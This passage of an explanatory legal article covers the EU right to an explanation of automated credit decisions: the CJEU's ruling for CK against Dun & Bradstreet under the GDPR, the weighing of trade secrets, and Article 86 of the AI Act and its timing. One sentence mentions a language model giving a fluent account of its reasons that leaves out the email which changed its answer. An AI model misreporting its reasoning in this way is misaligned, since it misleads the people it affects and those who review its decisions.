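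That court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would involve other people's data.

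The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the company had sent CK was false. The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment used against her had found that she wasn't creditworthy. If the information was false, the explanation had failed in the way that matters most to the person being assessed, because it described a different calculation from the one that decided her case. The court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

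The CJEU had already widened the reach of these rules in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation even when another company refuses the contract. For the same reason, a bank might not avoid the rules by having an officer sign each refusal, though much depends on how much of the decision the officer really makes.

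### What the company has to explain

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used.

The judges ruled that sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either. The company has to provide a concise explanation in plain language, even if the system is complex. A company that uses a model it can't explain therefore bears the legal risk instead of passing it to the customer.

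The Court also suggested what is in effect a counterfactual explanation. It said the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A letter that gave the loan applicant only a counterfactual about her debt could hide the role of her postcode. Such a letter seems to fail the requirement that people understand which data the company used, although the judges did not discuss an example like this. A careful bank would list the data its model used and give a counterfactual for each important item, including those the applicant can't change.

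The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal matter. A feature attribution that credits an input the model ignored would not describe the procedure actually applied, even if the customer found it helpful. A language model's fluent account of its reasons would also fail to describe it if the account left out the email that changed the model's answer. But the CJEU didn't say how to test an explanation, or how to choose between methods that give different main reasons for the same refusal.

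The judges wrote that the right's main purpose is to let people use their rights to express a view on the decision and contest it. Someone who doesn't understand the reasons can't do either effectively. The Court did not base the right on any effect on trust, so an explanation may serve its purpose even if it makes a customer angry enough to complain.

### Who weighs secrecy and other people's data

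The CJEU then turned to the conflict that company principles leave open. It didn't rank explanation above secrecy or privacy. Instead, it decided who should weigh them and how:

1. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court.
2. The authority or court examines the information and weighs the interests in that particular case.
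3. It decides how much the customer may see. Where possible, it should choose a way of informing her that doesn't infringe anyone else's rights.
4. The outcome should not be a refusal to tell her anything.

Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

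This procedure addresses a weakness in voluntary principles, because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. It also allows explanations to be checked without exposing anyone. CK can't run Dun & Bradstreet's model with altered data and has no right to browse other customers' scores, but an authority can demand access to both. In the vet's case, it could examine the real file, confirm that the bank had applied the same rule to both women, and let the bank send the applicant an invented example.

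To carry out this procedure, however, an authority would need staff who can test a model. The judgment also doesn't state how much leakage is acceptable, so two authorities could examine the same explanation and reach different conclusions. The procedure is slow as well. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, in a dispute over a contract worth 120 euros a year. Few refused customers will persist that long, so most will depend on companies following the judgment without a lawsuit.

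### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, or nearly alone. Many organisations instead use AI to advise an employee who then decides, as the loan officer does. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate right for some of these cases, set out in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site.

Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. She has this right only if several conditions are met:

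- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system of a type listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud.
- The decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives her this right, and no EU or national law makes an exception.

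According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the article also excludes one group of systems on the Annex III list, those used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers thus settled some conflicts between explanation and security in advance by leaving whole types of system outside the right. The customer whose five transfers looked like fraud has no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if explaining the decision would not have helped a thief.

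The last condition makes Article 86 a fallback. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives a person no right to an explanation. The rights under Article 86 and the GDPR also differ in content.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing | Those an organisation takes on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output |
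| Who explains | The organisation in control of the personal data | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| What it explains | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The second version could be more useful to the applicant because the bank would have to tell her how the officer combined the model's score with their own judgement. But it could also be less useful, because the bank might be able to describe the "main elements of the decision" without explaining how the model arrived at her score.

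BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a broader reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants people to learn enough from an explanation to recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they could complain to the authority that supervises the AI Act. BEUC notes that the CJEU interpreted "meaningful" by asking what people need to use their other rights, and that Article 86 uses the same word.

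That is a reasonable argument, but the article requires an explanation only of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. An organisation could plausibly reply that this doesn't include the quality of its training data. BEUC seems aware of the difficulty, since it asks for official guidelines and suggests changing the law if those prove insufficient. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly whenever they refuse. These proposals would do more than the present text to prevent explanations from replacing remedies, because each explanation would lead to a complaint procedure.

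### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers in a manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). Shortly before then, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They said that delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than expected.

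The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, confirms that the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers neither changed nor postponed Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right has formally applied since August 2026.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and lawmakers have postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue in December 2026 that its model isn't a high-risk system yet. The applicant could answer that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted her to wait. Until a court or the Commission settles this, she would do better to rely on the GDPR if the model effectively made the decision, or on any rights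 she has under consumer credit law.

Another clause could delay the right much longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private companies have no such deadline. Read literally, the clause would let a bank install a model in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never owe a refused applicant an explanation under Article 86. If the bank retrained the model on new loans every year, a court might have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.
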